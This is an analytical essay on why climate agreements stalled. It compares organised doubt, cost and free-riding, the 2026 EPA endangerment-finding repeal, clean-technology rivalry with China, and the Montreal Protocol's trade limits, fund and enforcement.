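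In Grist's *How the Global Climate Coalition derailed climate action*, Brulle says the coalition achieved "enormous success". He cites talking points for a 2001 meeting at which a State Department official was to tell the coalition that President Bush had rejected Kyoto partly because of its advice. But officials often flatter the lobbyists they meet, and Brulle acknowledges that many other groups were pressing for the same result.

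### Delay without denial

Many countries with little organised doubt about the science were still slow to act, which suggests that such doubt was not the main cause of delay. In 1992, the European Commission proposed a tax on carbon and energy, on condition that competitors such as the United States and Japan adopted something similar. European governments broadly accepted the science, but industry opposed the tax because of cost and competitiveness, Britain objected to taxes set in Brussels, and the proposal failed.

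Japan's government also accepted the science but in 2010 refused new Kyoto targets because the treaty did not bind the United States or China. China did not base its refusal of binding limits on doubts about warming. Norway has taxed carbon since 1991, yet its emissions in 2023 were only about 9% below the 1990 level, and it remains a major exporter of oil and gas.

Britain had prominent sceptics and, from 2009, a think tank that promoted their views, but it still cut its emissions by about half between 1990 and 2023. Almost every member of parliament supported its climate law, and sceptics never controlled a major party for long enough to stop the cuts.

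These comparisons suggest that delay did not depend on doubt, since cost, competition and free-riding were enough to slow countries that believed the scientists. Organised doubt seems to explain more about the sharp swings in American policy, because it gave one party a reason to reject the goal and not just the terms of a particular treaty. A better treaty, exemptions or a border charge might win over a senator who thinks Kyoto is unfair to steelworkers, but not one who thinks warming isn't real.

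### The American government's position in 2026

President Trump told the UN in September 2025 that climate change was a "con job", and in January 2026 he ordered the United States to leave the IPCC and other organisations. The government's legal position is more complicated. In 2009, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally determined that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" was the legal basis for limiting emissions from cars and supported later rules for power stations.

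The EPA rescinded the finding in February 2026. Its 2025 proposal to do so relied partly on a draft report by five researchers whom the Energy Department had chosen for their doubts about mainstream climate science. One was John Christy, whom Hagel had quoted in the Senate in 1997. The National Academies of Sciences responded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence had since grown stronger. In *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, Menton (2026), a blogger who supports the repeal, quotes a court filing in which its opponents state that a federal court found the group had broken transparency laws.

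In the final rule, the EPA said it was not relying on the report. It argued mainly that the Clean Air Act does not let it regulate cars to slow global warming. It also argued that limits on American vehicles would be futile because they would barely affect the climate. The futility argument does not require any doubt about the science, and it could justify inaction almost anywhere, since a single industry in a single country nearly always produces a small share of the world's emissions.

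States, cities and environmental groups have challenged the repeal. Chemnick (2026), in *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*, reports that environmental and health groups also accuse the EPA of not following adequate procedures. Six months after the first challenge, the court had not set a timetable for the main written arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) on Watts Up With That?, a blog that disputes mainstream climate science. Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation* describes the agency's later repeals as groundwork for abandoning climate regulation altogether, if the courts allow it.

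The repeal also has costs that do not depend on anyone's view of warming. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026) estimates that ending the standards for cars and power stations will cause about $780 billion of harm through ordinary air pollution, in addition to climate damage.

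## Did competition over clean technology help or hinder cooperation?

Governments that once feared the cost of cutting emissions now also compete to sell the technology for it, mainly solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles. Although a government that fears losing steel orders has a reason to delay climate policy, one that fears losing its car industry has a reason to get its companies building electric cars early. The vehicle rules that the EPA repealed would have pushed American carmakers to sell more electric cars, a business that China already dominates.

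### How far ahead is China?

The supply figures below come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy markets. The solar figures are from its *Recent trends*, and the battery and car figures are from its *Global EV Outlook 2026*. The capacity figures come from the Clean Investment Monitor, which tracks spending on clean technology.

| Product | China's share of world supply | Share of factory capacity, 2025 | Expected share of capacity, 2030 |
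|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 80% (panels, 2024) | 92% (cells) | about 92% |
| Battery cells | over 80% (2025) | 84% | 71% |
| Electric cars | 70–75% (2025) | 69% | 56% |

Solar panel prices had already fallen sharply before the Paris conference, and they roughly halved again between 2023 and 2025. Battery packs cost 92% less than in 2010 after inflation, despite a rare increase in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026). The IEA's *Despite headwinds, the markets for clean energy technologies and fuels are expanding* reports that about 80% of the world's solar and wind power now costs less over the life of the plant than power from coal or gas.

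China's CO2 emissions have been roughly flat or falling since March 2024. *China’s quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid* (Myllyvirta, 2026) reports that they fell by 3.1% in the third quarter of 2026 from a year earlier. Output from solar, wind and nuclear power grew more than twice as much as electricity demand, so coal plants ran less. Electric vehicles reached a record 67% of passenger car sales in September.

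Clean technology does not explain all of the fall in China's CO2 emissions in the second quarter of 2026. A construction slump reduced steel and cement output, and the Iran conflict disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. *China's CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026* (Myllyvirta, 2026) reports that electric vehicles and public transport grew too little to account for that spring's drop in oil use, which leaves changes in people's behaviour as the other explanation.

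Chinese exports also reduce emissions elsewhere. Kommersant's *AP* (2026) cites an estimate that the clean technology China exported in 2026 will avoid about 450 million tonnes of CO2 a year, roughly what Brazil emits, and 8.4 billion tonnes over the products' lifetimes. The headline of Delgado (2026), *'This is a pivot point for the outlook of global energy'*, puts the saving at 24% of global emissions, but that figure compares about two decades of savings with one year of emissions. The annual saving is about 1.3% of annual global emissions.

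*China's clean-energy exports in 2024 alone will cut overseas CO2* (Myllyvirta, 2025) estimated that these exports cut emissions outside China by 1%. That is a large effect for one year's exports, and the next year's will add to it. Not all of these savings are due to China, because some buyers would have found other suppliers without it, but they would probably have paid more and bought less.

### How can rivals supply a public good?

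The cost of many manufactured products falls by a fairly steady percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. For solar panels, it has fallen by about 20% per doubling, so ten doublings cut the cost by almost 90% (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). A subsidy that expands output therefore makes the product cheaper for everyone who buys it later, including people in countries that didn't help pay for the subsidy.

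Several countries helped develop solar power without a treaty assigning their roles. The United States funded early research, and Germany began paying households and companies to install panels in the 1990s. China then subsidised factories with cheap credit, electricity and raw materials, and by 2012 its companies took more than half of the world's revenue from solar panels.

In the two-state game above, A will cut alone once clean technology lowers the cost of cutting below 3, its gain from slower warming. A state that cares about relative gains needs a lower cost, because B also gains 3 and pays nothing. Under Grieco's formula, A will cut alone only if

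cost ≤ 3 / (1 + k)

When k is 1, A will cut only if the cost is 1.5 or less. If clean energy is as cheap as fossil fuel, the cost is zero and A will cut no matter how much it cares about the gap. But if A has to buy the technology from B, B's profit reopens the gap, and a large enough k can again lead A to refuse.

*Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking* (Melnick, 2025) found, in data on climate laws from 1990 to 2024, that countries tended to do more when others did more. Free-riding should have the opposite effect. Across 40 countries, when the average strictness of other countries' environmental policies rose by one point on a six-point scale, a country's own score tended to be about 0.9 points higher the next year. Melnick attributes this to governments learning from one another that green policies can be worthwhile. These are correlations, and falling technology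 prices could produce the same pattern by making action cheaper for every country at once.

### When does protecting an infant industry help the climate?

A government that wants its own solar industry may block cheap imports until its companies have learned to compete. This makes panels more expensive now but may make them cheaper later. *Industrial policy and global public goods provision* (Andres, 2024) models this trade-off with two countries, a leader and a laggard, over two periods. The laggard's production costs start higher but fall to the leader's level in the second period if its company makes anything in the first.

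If the countries trade from the start, the leader's company sets its price just below the laggard's cost and takes both markets. The laggard never produces, so it never catches up, and the price stays there. If the laggard blocks trade in the first period, each country has a monopoly and prices are even higher, but the laggard's company learns by producing. When trade opens, the two companies are equally efficient, and competition brings the price down to cost.

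Suppose the leader can make a panel for $100, and each country would buy 100 panels at that price and one fewer for every extra dollar. Andres's equations then give these total sales over both periods:

| Laggard's initial cost | Trade in both periods | Protection first, then trade |
|---|---|---|
| $110 | 360 panels | 295 panels |
| $140 | 240 panels | 280 panels |

Protection increases the use of clean energy only if the laggard starts far enough behind, which in this example means a cost above about $129. Whether a country is better off also depends on profits and on the climate benefit of each panel, which the two countries share equally. Andres finds three conditions:

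- **The laggard** gains from protection if its initial cost disadvantage exceeds a certain threshold.
- **Both countries together** gain only above a higher threshold, and only if the climate benefit per panel is more than (a − c)/24. Here a is the price at which nobody buys ($200) and c is the leader's cost ($100), so the minimum is about $4.
- **The leader** gains only above a still higher threshold, and only if the climate benefit is more than a − c, or $100.

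The thresholds vary with the climate benefit. If the laggard's initial cost is $140, protection makes the two countries better off overall when each panel brings more than $42.50 of climate benefit. The leader gains only if that benefit exceeds $222.50, because it loses its profits from the laggard's customers. The two governments can therefore disagree about protection even if they agree on the size of the climate benefit.

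These results assume that governments cannot use subsidies. If they can subsidise both buyers and producers, the laggard does better by trading from the start. It offers its own company a subsidy that almost closes the cost gap, which forces the leader to sell at cost. If governments can subsidise only buyers, the laggard again prefers to block trade first. Andres concludes that a trade agreement for clean technology is most likely to help if it allows production subsidies, which are open to challenge under current trade rules.

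China's rise in solar looks more like the version with production subsidies, since its companies grew largely by exporting to markets such as Germany. Much as the model predicts for established producers, the United States imposed duties on Chinese panels in 2012 and the EU followed in 2013, although their own consumers benefited from the low prices.

The model offers only weak support for American tariffs now that China is the leader. In the model, the laggard catches up automatically, but Andres cites evidence that rules requiring local production are not enough to build an industry. The model's gains from protection also come from ending the leader's excessive prices. The world's ten largest solar manufacturers lost $4.5 billion in 2024, according to the IEA, so there were no monopoly profits for American competitors to eliminate. That could change if Chinese companies later use their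 dominance to raise prices.

### What have American tariffs and subsidies done?

In 2022, Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history. It gave tax credits to clean power stations and factories, and up to $7,500 to people who bought electric cars assembled in North America. Further conditions discouraged carmakers from using Chinese batteries and minerals. In 2024, President Biden raised tariffs to 100% on Chinese electric cars and 50% on Chinese solar cells.

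President Trump signed a law in July 2025 that removed much of this support. It ended the credit for car buyers that September. Wind and solar farms that begin construction after 4 July 2026 can claim credits only if they are running by the end of 2027. The law kept credits for making solar panels and batteries, which phase out from 2030, but set stricter limits on Chinese involvement.

Both sides used rivalry with China as an argument. Supporters of the 2022 law said subsidies would help American factories compete. In an executive order issued days after he signed the 2025 law, Trump said subsidies for wind and solar power made the country dependent on supply chains controlled by foreign adversaries.

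Between 2023 and 2025, American production as a share of demand rose by 40 percentage points for solar panels and 25 points for battery cells. The IEA attributes much of this increase to tariffs, and estimates that tax credits and changes in trade offset about half of the resulting rise in average costs.

Kothari reports in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* that average battery prices in North America rose by 16% in 2026, to $145 per kilowatt-hour, partly because of tariffs. Prices fell by 4% to $130 in Europe and rose slightly to $88 in China. At these prices, a 60-kilowatt-hour car battery costs about $8,700 in North America and $5,300 in China. Tariffs cannot explain the whole difference, because Europe also pays much more than China. Colthorpe (2026), in *Lazard*, reports that large-scale battery storage in the United States has become more expensive since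 restrictions on Chinese cells took effect.

Tariffs have done less to slow clean energy worldwide. The average announced tariff on solar products rose ninefold in 2024 to about 36%, yet trade in clean technology reached a record in 2025, according to the IEA's *The market value of key energy technologies reached record levels in 2025*. Countries that sharply raised their tariffs buy only about 15% of the world's clean-technology imports. Solar panels make up only 10–15% of the price of a typical rooftop system in many rich countries, so even a 50% tariff on them would add just 5–7.5% to the total, much less than the same tariff would add to the price of a finished car.

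Chinese producers have responded by selling elsewhere. Outside China, Europe and the United States, imports from China made up 55% of electric car sales in 2025, up from about 10% in 2021. Canada had matched the American tariff of 100%, but in early 2026 it agreed to lower its own tariff for a limited number of Chinese cars in return for lower Chinese tariffs on Canadian farm products.

Importers also depend on Chinese policy. According to *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？* (Lu, 2026), China cut its tax rebate for battery exports from 9% to 6% in April 2026 and will abolish it in January 2027. Foreign buyers have benefited from Chinese subsidies, but no agreement entitles them to keep benefiting.

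### Is it dangerous to depend on a rival?

China makes 95% of the world's solar wafers, the thin slices of silicon used to make solar cells, and 97% of battery anode material, according to pv magazine's *China’s clean tech manufacturing dominance a supply chain risk* (2026). A country can therefore assemble its own panels and batteries and still depend on China. The IEA estimates that if China stopped exporting batteries and their components, electric car factories elsewhere would lose about $17 billion of output a month. China has already restricted exports of rare earths used in wind turbines and electric cars.

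Dependence on Chinese solar panels is less dangerous than dependence on imported oil in one respect. Drivers soon run out of fuel if oil deliveries stop, but installed panels keep working for decades after trade stops, so a Chinese embargo would mainly slow new construction. The IEA warns of a separate risk that attacks on software and other digital controls could disrupt equipment that is already running.

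Governments can reduce these risks by stockpiling or by paying for a few factories outside China, at the stages of production where alternatives are scarce. Broad tariffs on finished products are poorly suited to this because they raise the price of a solar farm without necessarily creating another source of wafers.

### Was this cooperation?

Climate concerns helped create the market for clean technology. Germany's early subsidies were a poor way to get cheap electricity at the time, and the Paris pledges gave manufacturers some reason to expect future demand. But China also wanted cleaner air, less imported oil and new export industries. The IEA finds that demand depends increasingly on cost and energy security rather than climate policy.

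When governments tried to cooperate directly on clean technology, they mostly failed. In 2001 they agreed to negotiate lower trade barriers for environmental goods, but they have still not reached a deal covering the whole World Trade Organization. Although cheaper solar panels would help every importer cut emissions, governments were unwilling to expose their own producers to competition.

Clean technology has therefore reduced emissions mostly because of competition that happened to help the climate. Competition could help because engineers found substitutes that became cheaper than the harmful products, as they also did for many ozone-depleting chemicals. Solar panels and batteries were well suited to becoming cheaper because factories can make them in huge numbers and improve them with each generation.

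Without a cheap clean alternative to ordinary production, steelmakers have been slow to invest. Since 2020, companies have announced plants that could make 105 million tonnes of near-zero-emission steel a year, about 5% of current world production, but have made final investment decisions on only 5% of that capacity. The IEA expects such steel to cost significantly more than ordinary steel in most regions for the next decade, so producers still need subsidies or a carbon price with a border charge like the EU's.

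Cheap clean technology also does not by itself close the coal plants it competes with. China continues to build coal power stations at close to record rates, although its existing ones are running for fewer hours and earning less. Competition gives governments much less reason to close coal plants early than to sell solar panels. Selling more panels can make a coal plant unprofitable, but a government that closes one early gains no export market and may have to compensate its owners and workers.

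## Why did the Montreal Protocol succeed where climate agreements stalled?

No treaty requires governments to close coal plants, but in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 they agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer in the upper atmosphere, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. These were mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. Every country has since joined the treaty. According to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers it, members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

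CFCs posed the same basic problem as CO2. They mix through the whole atmosphere and some last for a century, so countries were tempted to free-ride. Companies also raised the same fears about foreign competition.

### Were producers afraid of foreign rivals?

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the ozone layer and release chlorine that destroys ozone. American consumers soon cut their purchases of spray cans by more than half, and in 1978 the EPA banned CFCs from most of them. A study by Gladwin, Ugelow and Walter in Siebert's *Global Environmental Resources* (1982) found that the American share of world CFC emissions fell from about half to a fifth. They thought the ban had given other countries a "free ride" and weakened Washington's bargaining position.

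They also interviewed European executives. Makers of soft foam could accept limits on CFCs only if Europe and the United States had identical rules. The foam makers expected regulators to restrict how companies made foam but not what they sold, which would let foreign firms sell freely in countries that had banned production. British spray-can makers were worried because S.C. Johnson's market share had fallen from 8% to 7% after it gave up CFCs.

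Each side then proposed rules that suited its own industry. From 1983, the United States asked other countries to ban CFC sprays, as it already had. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have let its producers keep increasing output because they had unused capacity. Sunstein (2007) reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that Europeans suspected Washington of supporting strict controls because American companies had secretly developed substitutes. Britain, which earned a lot from exporting CFCs, was especially protective of its main producer, Imperial Chemical Industries.

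### Why did DuPont change sides?

DuPont, an American company, was the world's largest CFC producer. In the 1970s, one of its executives told senators that the link between CFCs and ozone loss was "purely speculative". In 1986, the company endorsed an international limit on CFCs.

DuPont had identified possible CFC substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped working on them around 1980. They would have cost several times as much as CFCs, and few customers would have paid more by choice. It is therefore doubtful that DuPont had secretly finished developing a substitute, as the Europeans suspected. But they were right that DuPont could gain from a treaty, because a limit on CFCs would create a market for the substitutes. CFCs also brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue and weren't very profitable.

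American producers had another reason to want a treaty. A lawsuit by environmentalists was pushing the EPA towards further limits at home, and in 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask President Reagan for aggressive action. If limits were coming anyway, American companies wanted their rivals to face them too. In asking for a treaty, DuPont warned that without broad participation, production would move to countries outside it. Ten years later, American senators made the same argument about steel to oppose a treaty.

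### What had scientists settled by 1987?

By 1987, scientists knew that CFCs were building up in the air and that chlorine destroys ozone. In 1985, British researchers reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957, far more than anyone had predicted. A major assessment in 1986 concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large ozone losses.

Scientists did not yet know what caused this "ozone hole". Some blamed chlorine, and others blamed winds or the solar cycle. Research aircraft were flying through the hole while negotiators met in Montreal that September. NASA announced the first results, which pointed to chlorine, two weeks after governments signed the treaty. Scientists also had not confirmed that ozone was thinning over the heavily populated northern hemisphere. A panel set up by NASA confirmed this on 15 March 1988, the day after the US Senate unanimously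 approved the treaty.

DuPont's chairman had written to senators earlier that month that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Nine days after the panel reported, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. The timing suggests that DuPont was responding to the science and not only following a commercial plan.

Differences in scientific certainty cannot easily explain why the US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol in 1988 but rejected the terms of a climate treaty in 1997. In both years, scientists could explain how the gases did harm but still disagreed about some of the measurements.

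### How did the treaty make it costly to stay out?

The negotiators settled on a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998, a compromise between the 95% cut the United States had proposed and the freeze the European Community wanted. The treaty would take effect only after at least 11 countries, together responsible for two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption in 1986, had ratified it. American negotiators had wanted that share to be about 90%. The threshold let a country ratify early without fear that its companies would face limits while most of their competitors did not.

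Members also agreed to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later stopped importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. The economist Scott Barrett, who co-designed the threshold experiments described earlier, argues in his book *Environment and Statecraft* that these trade limits changed countries' incentives.

Suppose ten equal countries can each join a treaty to give up CFCs. Giving them up costs a country 3 and brings every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. Without trade limits, each country is 2 better off staying out, however many others join. Now suppose members restrict trade with non-members, and each restricted trading relationship costs both countries involved 1.

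| Other countries that have joined | Trade loss outside the treaty | Trade loss inside the treaty | Net gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | −11 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 7 |

Once six others have joined, staying out costs a country more than it saves. With fewer members, each country prefers to wait, so the trade limits turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. A minimum number of ratifications helps countries get past that point. If the treaty takes effect only after seven of the ten ratify, the first six risk nothing by ratifying early. The seventh gains 7 from everyone's cuts, pays 3 for its own and loses 3 in trade, so it is 1 better off than with no treaty.

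Trade threats work only if other countries believe them. Barrett thinks the Montreal Protocol's threats were believable because members had a reason to carry them out. If members kept trading freely with non-members, CFC production could move to those countries and undo the members' cuts. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, is the usual example of a country that joined largely to protect its trade.

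The same design would fail if CFCs were much harder to replace. If a country lost 12 instead of 3 by giving them up, it would still be better off by 2 outside the treaty, even after the other nine had joined. Members could restrict more trade, but they would also lose more themselves.

### What brought in China and India?

China and India argued that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had used more than 90% of its CFCs. In response, the negotiators let developing countries delay each limit by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year, about a quarter of the American level. But China had over a billion people, so its allowance would have been more than 300,000 tonnes a year, roughly what the United States used in 1986.

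China and India still stayed out at first. In London in 1990, governments replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out and created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of switching. Rich countries promised $160 million for the first three years, and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theory analysis, argues that developing countries could have bargained for more money and that the ten-year delay made the agreement less stable.

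The fund has stayed small compared with climate finance. In November 2026, members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, almost half of it left over from earlier budgets. That is about $230 million a year, less than a thousandth of the $300 billion a year promised for climate action by 2035.

Sunstein points out that the Montreal Protocol would have failed the test the Senate set for a climate treaty in the Byrd–Hagel resolution, because developing countries did not have to act in the same period as Americans. The senators who approved the protocol in 1988 had less reason to worry about this, because developing countries' delay had a fixed end, unlike the exemption in the Berlin Mandate, and the trade limits stopped companies from escaping the rules by moving to a country outside the treaty.

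### How much did the United States stand to gain?

Sunstein compares the expected value of the two treaties to Americans. The Montreal estimates come from the EPA and are in 1985 dollars. The Kyoto estimates draw on work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer and are in 1990 dollars.

| Billions of dollars | Montreal, with other countries | Montreal cuts by the US alone | Kyoto, with other countries | Kyoto cuts by the US alone |
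|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 1,373 | 12 | 0 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 | 325 | 325 |
| Net benefit | 3,554 | 1,352 | −313 | −325 |

Most of the Montreal Protocol's expected benefit came from preventing skin cancer. The EPA projected more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165 if nobody limited CFCs. The United States used so much of the world's CFCs that it could delay the damage to the ozone layer by itself. By 2050, the EPA expected the ozone layer to shrink by 15.7% without controls, by 10.4% if only the United States acted, and by 1.9% under the treaty.

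If the United States had cut CFCs alone, ozone loss by 2100 would have been 49% instead of 50%, because other countries' use would have grown. But delaying the loss would still have been worth about 65 times what the cuts cost. The United States therefore did not face a prisoner's dilemma over CFCs, because it would gain from cutting them whatever other countries did. Other countries' participation added another $2.2 trillion of benefits at no extra cost to Americans.

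The table probably exaggerates the difference between the treaties. The EPA counted deaths far into the future and discounted them only lightly. A dollar of benefit a century from now is worth about 14 cents today at a discount rate of 2% a year, but less than 1 cent at 5%. Nordhaus and Boyer expected Kyoto to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, and the estimates did not include the benefits of any stronger agreements it might lead to. Their book came out in 2000, so it could not have influenced the Senate's vote in 1997, but Sunstein claims only that senators had a rough sense of these costs and benefits.

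The difference is still too large to come from the method alone. The benefits of acting alone on CFCs could have been a fiftieth of the estimate and still exceeded the cost, while Kyoto's benefits would have had to be 27 times as large for the United States to break even.

### Why were CFCs easier to replace than fossil fuels?

A few dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter, so governments could limit production at the factory without regulating every refrigerator owner. CO2 comes from power stations, steel mills, boilers and more than a billion vehicles. Companies that sell fossil fuels also cannot switch to a similar product as easily as a chemical company can.

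Some substitutes for CFCs were already cheap. Gladwin and his colleagues reported that hydrocarbon gases cost less than CFCs as propellants for spray cans, although they were flammable and some smelled. Electronics companies later found that they could clean circuit boards with water, or skip the cleaning. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration, but a new refrigerant did not require a new energy system. Solar power, by contrast, became cheap only decades after governments began negotiating about the climate.

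People could also picture a hole in a protective shield and a higher risk of skin cancer more easily than a gradual change in average temperature. But European consumers had access to the same science as Americans and showed little interest for years, so a frightening danger was not enough to produce action everywhere.

### What happened when someone cheated?

By 2010, members of the Montreal Protocol were supposed to have stopped nearly all production of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that since 2012 its concentration in the air had fallen only about half as fast as before. This implied that someone was releasing roughly 13,000 extra tonnes a year. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam companies that admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper.

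In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used readings from South Korea and Japan to trace 40–60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Chinese government questioned the scale of the problem but inspected more than a thousand companies, closed illegal plants and expanded its own monitoring. Worldwide emissions fell from about 69,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2018 to about 52,000 in 2019, and emissions from eastern China returned to roughly their earlier level.

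China corrected the CFC-11 problem without any trade sanctions, which is a good sign for the treaty. But detection took about five years, which was too slow, and it depended too much on luck, since the monitoring stations happened to be downwind of the factories. CFC-11 is also much easier to track than CO2 because it has no natural sources, so any unexplained rise must come from human activity.

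The gaps in monitoring remain. At their meeting in November 2026, members could not agree on new monitoring stations or measures against illegal trade. Scientists also measure more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, in the atmosphere than countries report emitting. Members responded by encouraging countries to share data voluntarily and asking for more research.

### Why did American industry support the Kigali Amendment?

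Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In Kigali in 2016, the parties to the Protocol agreed to reduce HFC production and use. Developed countries must cut theirs by 85% by 2036, while China and most other developing countries have until 2045 to cut theirs by 80%. Some hot countries, including India, have a later schedule. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that 175 of the 198 parties have ratified the agreement, and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

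American manufacturers supported the amendment because they expected to profit from it. Companies such as Honeywell and Chemours, formerly part of DuPont, held patents on replacements for HFCs. A study for industry groups predicted that joining would create 33,000 American manufacturing jobs by 2027 and increase exports by $5 billion. The amendment also limits trade in HFCs with non-members from 2033, so companies in a country that stayed out could lose foreign customers.

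The Senate approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27 in September 2022. Senators had first agreed, by 96 to 0, that the United States should try to end China's treatment as a developing country under the treaty. They objected to China's easier terms as unanimously as they had in 1997, but this time more than two-thirds still voted to join. Distrust of China was evidently not enough to stop a climate agreement when American companies stood to gain from it.

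The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the Kigali Amendment will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100. That is more than countries' Paris pledges for 2030 and 2035 would avoid compared with current policies, though the Kigali estimate assumes HFC use would otherwise have grown quickly.

### Is the ozone layer recovering?

Scientists assess the ozone layer for the treaty's members every four years. The full 2026 report is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The 2022 assessment projected that, if countries kept to their policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 in most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica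 have fallen by about a third, relative to their level before the hole appeared, since peaking around 2000.

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor indicator of recovery. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest since 1979, which the Ozone Secretariat attributes mainly to unusually strong winds that trapped cold air over Antarctica.

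A more lasting concern is that the treaty does not limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products. Negotiators exempted them because they assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues conclude in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026) that these emissions are slowing the recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that the emissions and debris from spacecraft could together delay it by up to a decade.

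### Was it low cost, clever design or fear?

The difference in cost best explains why the United States led the effort on ozone but resisted Kyoto. *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, 1994) similarly proposes that countries push for strict rules when they expect serious harm from a problem and low costs from addressing it. This explanation also fits Britain, which became more willing to act as Imperial Chemical Industries saw that it could sell substitutes for CFCs.

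But the cost looked high at first. In 1982, Gladwin and his colleagues expected further American cuts to be enormously expensive and to achieve little unless other countries joined in. Costs later turned out even lower than the EPA had forecast, partly because the treaty gave companies a reason to look for alternatives.

The treaty's design explains why so many countries joined better than it explains why there was a treaty at all. Trade limits and the Multilateral Fund gave hesitant countries reasons to join, but someone first had to want a treaty enough to propose them. Fear of the danger supplied much of that motive, since the enormous benefits the EPA estimated were mostly the dollar value of preventing cancer deaths. Fear also helps explain why governments moved from a 50% cut to a complete phase-out within three years, after scientists linked the ozone hole to CFCs.

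Methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, helps separate cost from the other two explanations. The same treaty and fund covered it, and it posed the same danger to the ozone layer, but American strawberry growers had no equally good substitute. They complained that Mexican competitors could use it for ten years longer. Developed countries were supposed to stop using it in 2005, but that year the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of its 1991 consumption, and it kept requesting them for about another decade.

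## Was the obstacle fear of rivals, free-riding or opposition at home?

The strawberry growers objected to both the cost of change and Mexican competition, and opponents of climate agreements also cited both cost and foreign competition. Governments may have feared a rival's relative gains, hoped to free-ride, or given in to people at home who stood to lose. Stated reasons cannot show which explanation is right, but behaviour can help, because the three explanations sometimes predict different actions.

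### Does the pattern of cooperation show fear of rivals?

Grieco's idea was that states care about the gap between their own gains and others'. Grundig (2006), in *Patterns of International Cooperation and the Explanatory Power of Relative Gains*, extended this idea from two states to many. He built one model for benefits that countries can withhold from each other, such as low tariffs, and another for benefits that everyone receives, such as a stable climate. The models predicted more cooperation on trade and ozone than on climate. Grundig found that governments had cooperated much less on climate than on trade or ozone, and concluded that analysts could not ignore explanations based on power.

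His approach is also relevant to Snidal's claim that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. A research proposal on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, argues that this claim is wrong for public goods, which states enjoy whether or not they contribute.

But ordinary self-interest predicts the same ranking. By Sunstein's figures, cutting CFCs unilaterally would have been worth about 65 times its cost to the United States. If other countries had benefited equally, k in Grieco's formula (the weight a state puts on the gap between others' gains and its own) would have had to exceed 64 before the United States refused. Kyoto would have cost the United States far more than it gained, so it was a bad deal even with k at zero. Free-riding also explains why cooperation on trade is easier, since countries can keep their tariffs high against a partner that does not lower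 its own. Grundig's comparison is therefore consistent with fear of rivals but is weak evidence for it.

Comparing how a country treats rivals and allies on the same issue is more informative. The Soviet Union joined the Montreal Protocol in 1988, while it was still America's main military rival. The senators who attacked Kyoto objected to both Europe's plan to share a target and China's exemption. Neither case looks like a refusal to cooperate with one dangerous competitor.

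*Great power politics, order transition, and climate governance* gives rivalry a larger role, blaming the failure to deal seriously with climate change on a struggle between the United States and China over the nature of the global order. That struggle could explain why China suspended climate talks over Taiwan in 2022. It explains less well why, between 2014 and 2016, the two governments announced targets together and later joined the Paris Agreement, although neither had given up its ambitions.

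Relative gains may matter more when governments discuss money, because a payment goes straight to a rival's treasury, while a looser emission limit helps it only indirectly. *Neoclassical realism and international climate change politics* (2014) argues that the transfers involved in climate policy may lead some states to keep resources at home for future emergencies. At Copenhagen, the United States ruled out public climate funds for China, which fits this argument. But American voters might have objected to paying China even if they had not feared its power.

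Technology provides a better example. In 2024, the United States set a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars, compared with 2.5% on those from most other countries. It turned away cheap clean technology mainly because China made it. But American carmakers also had their own reasons to want protection from the cheapest producer.

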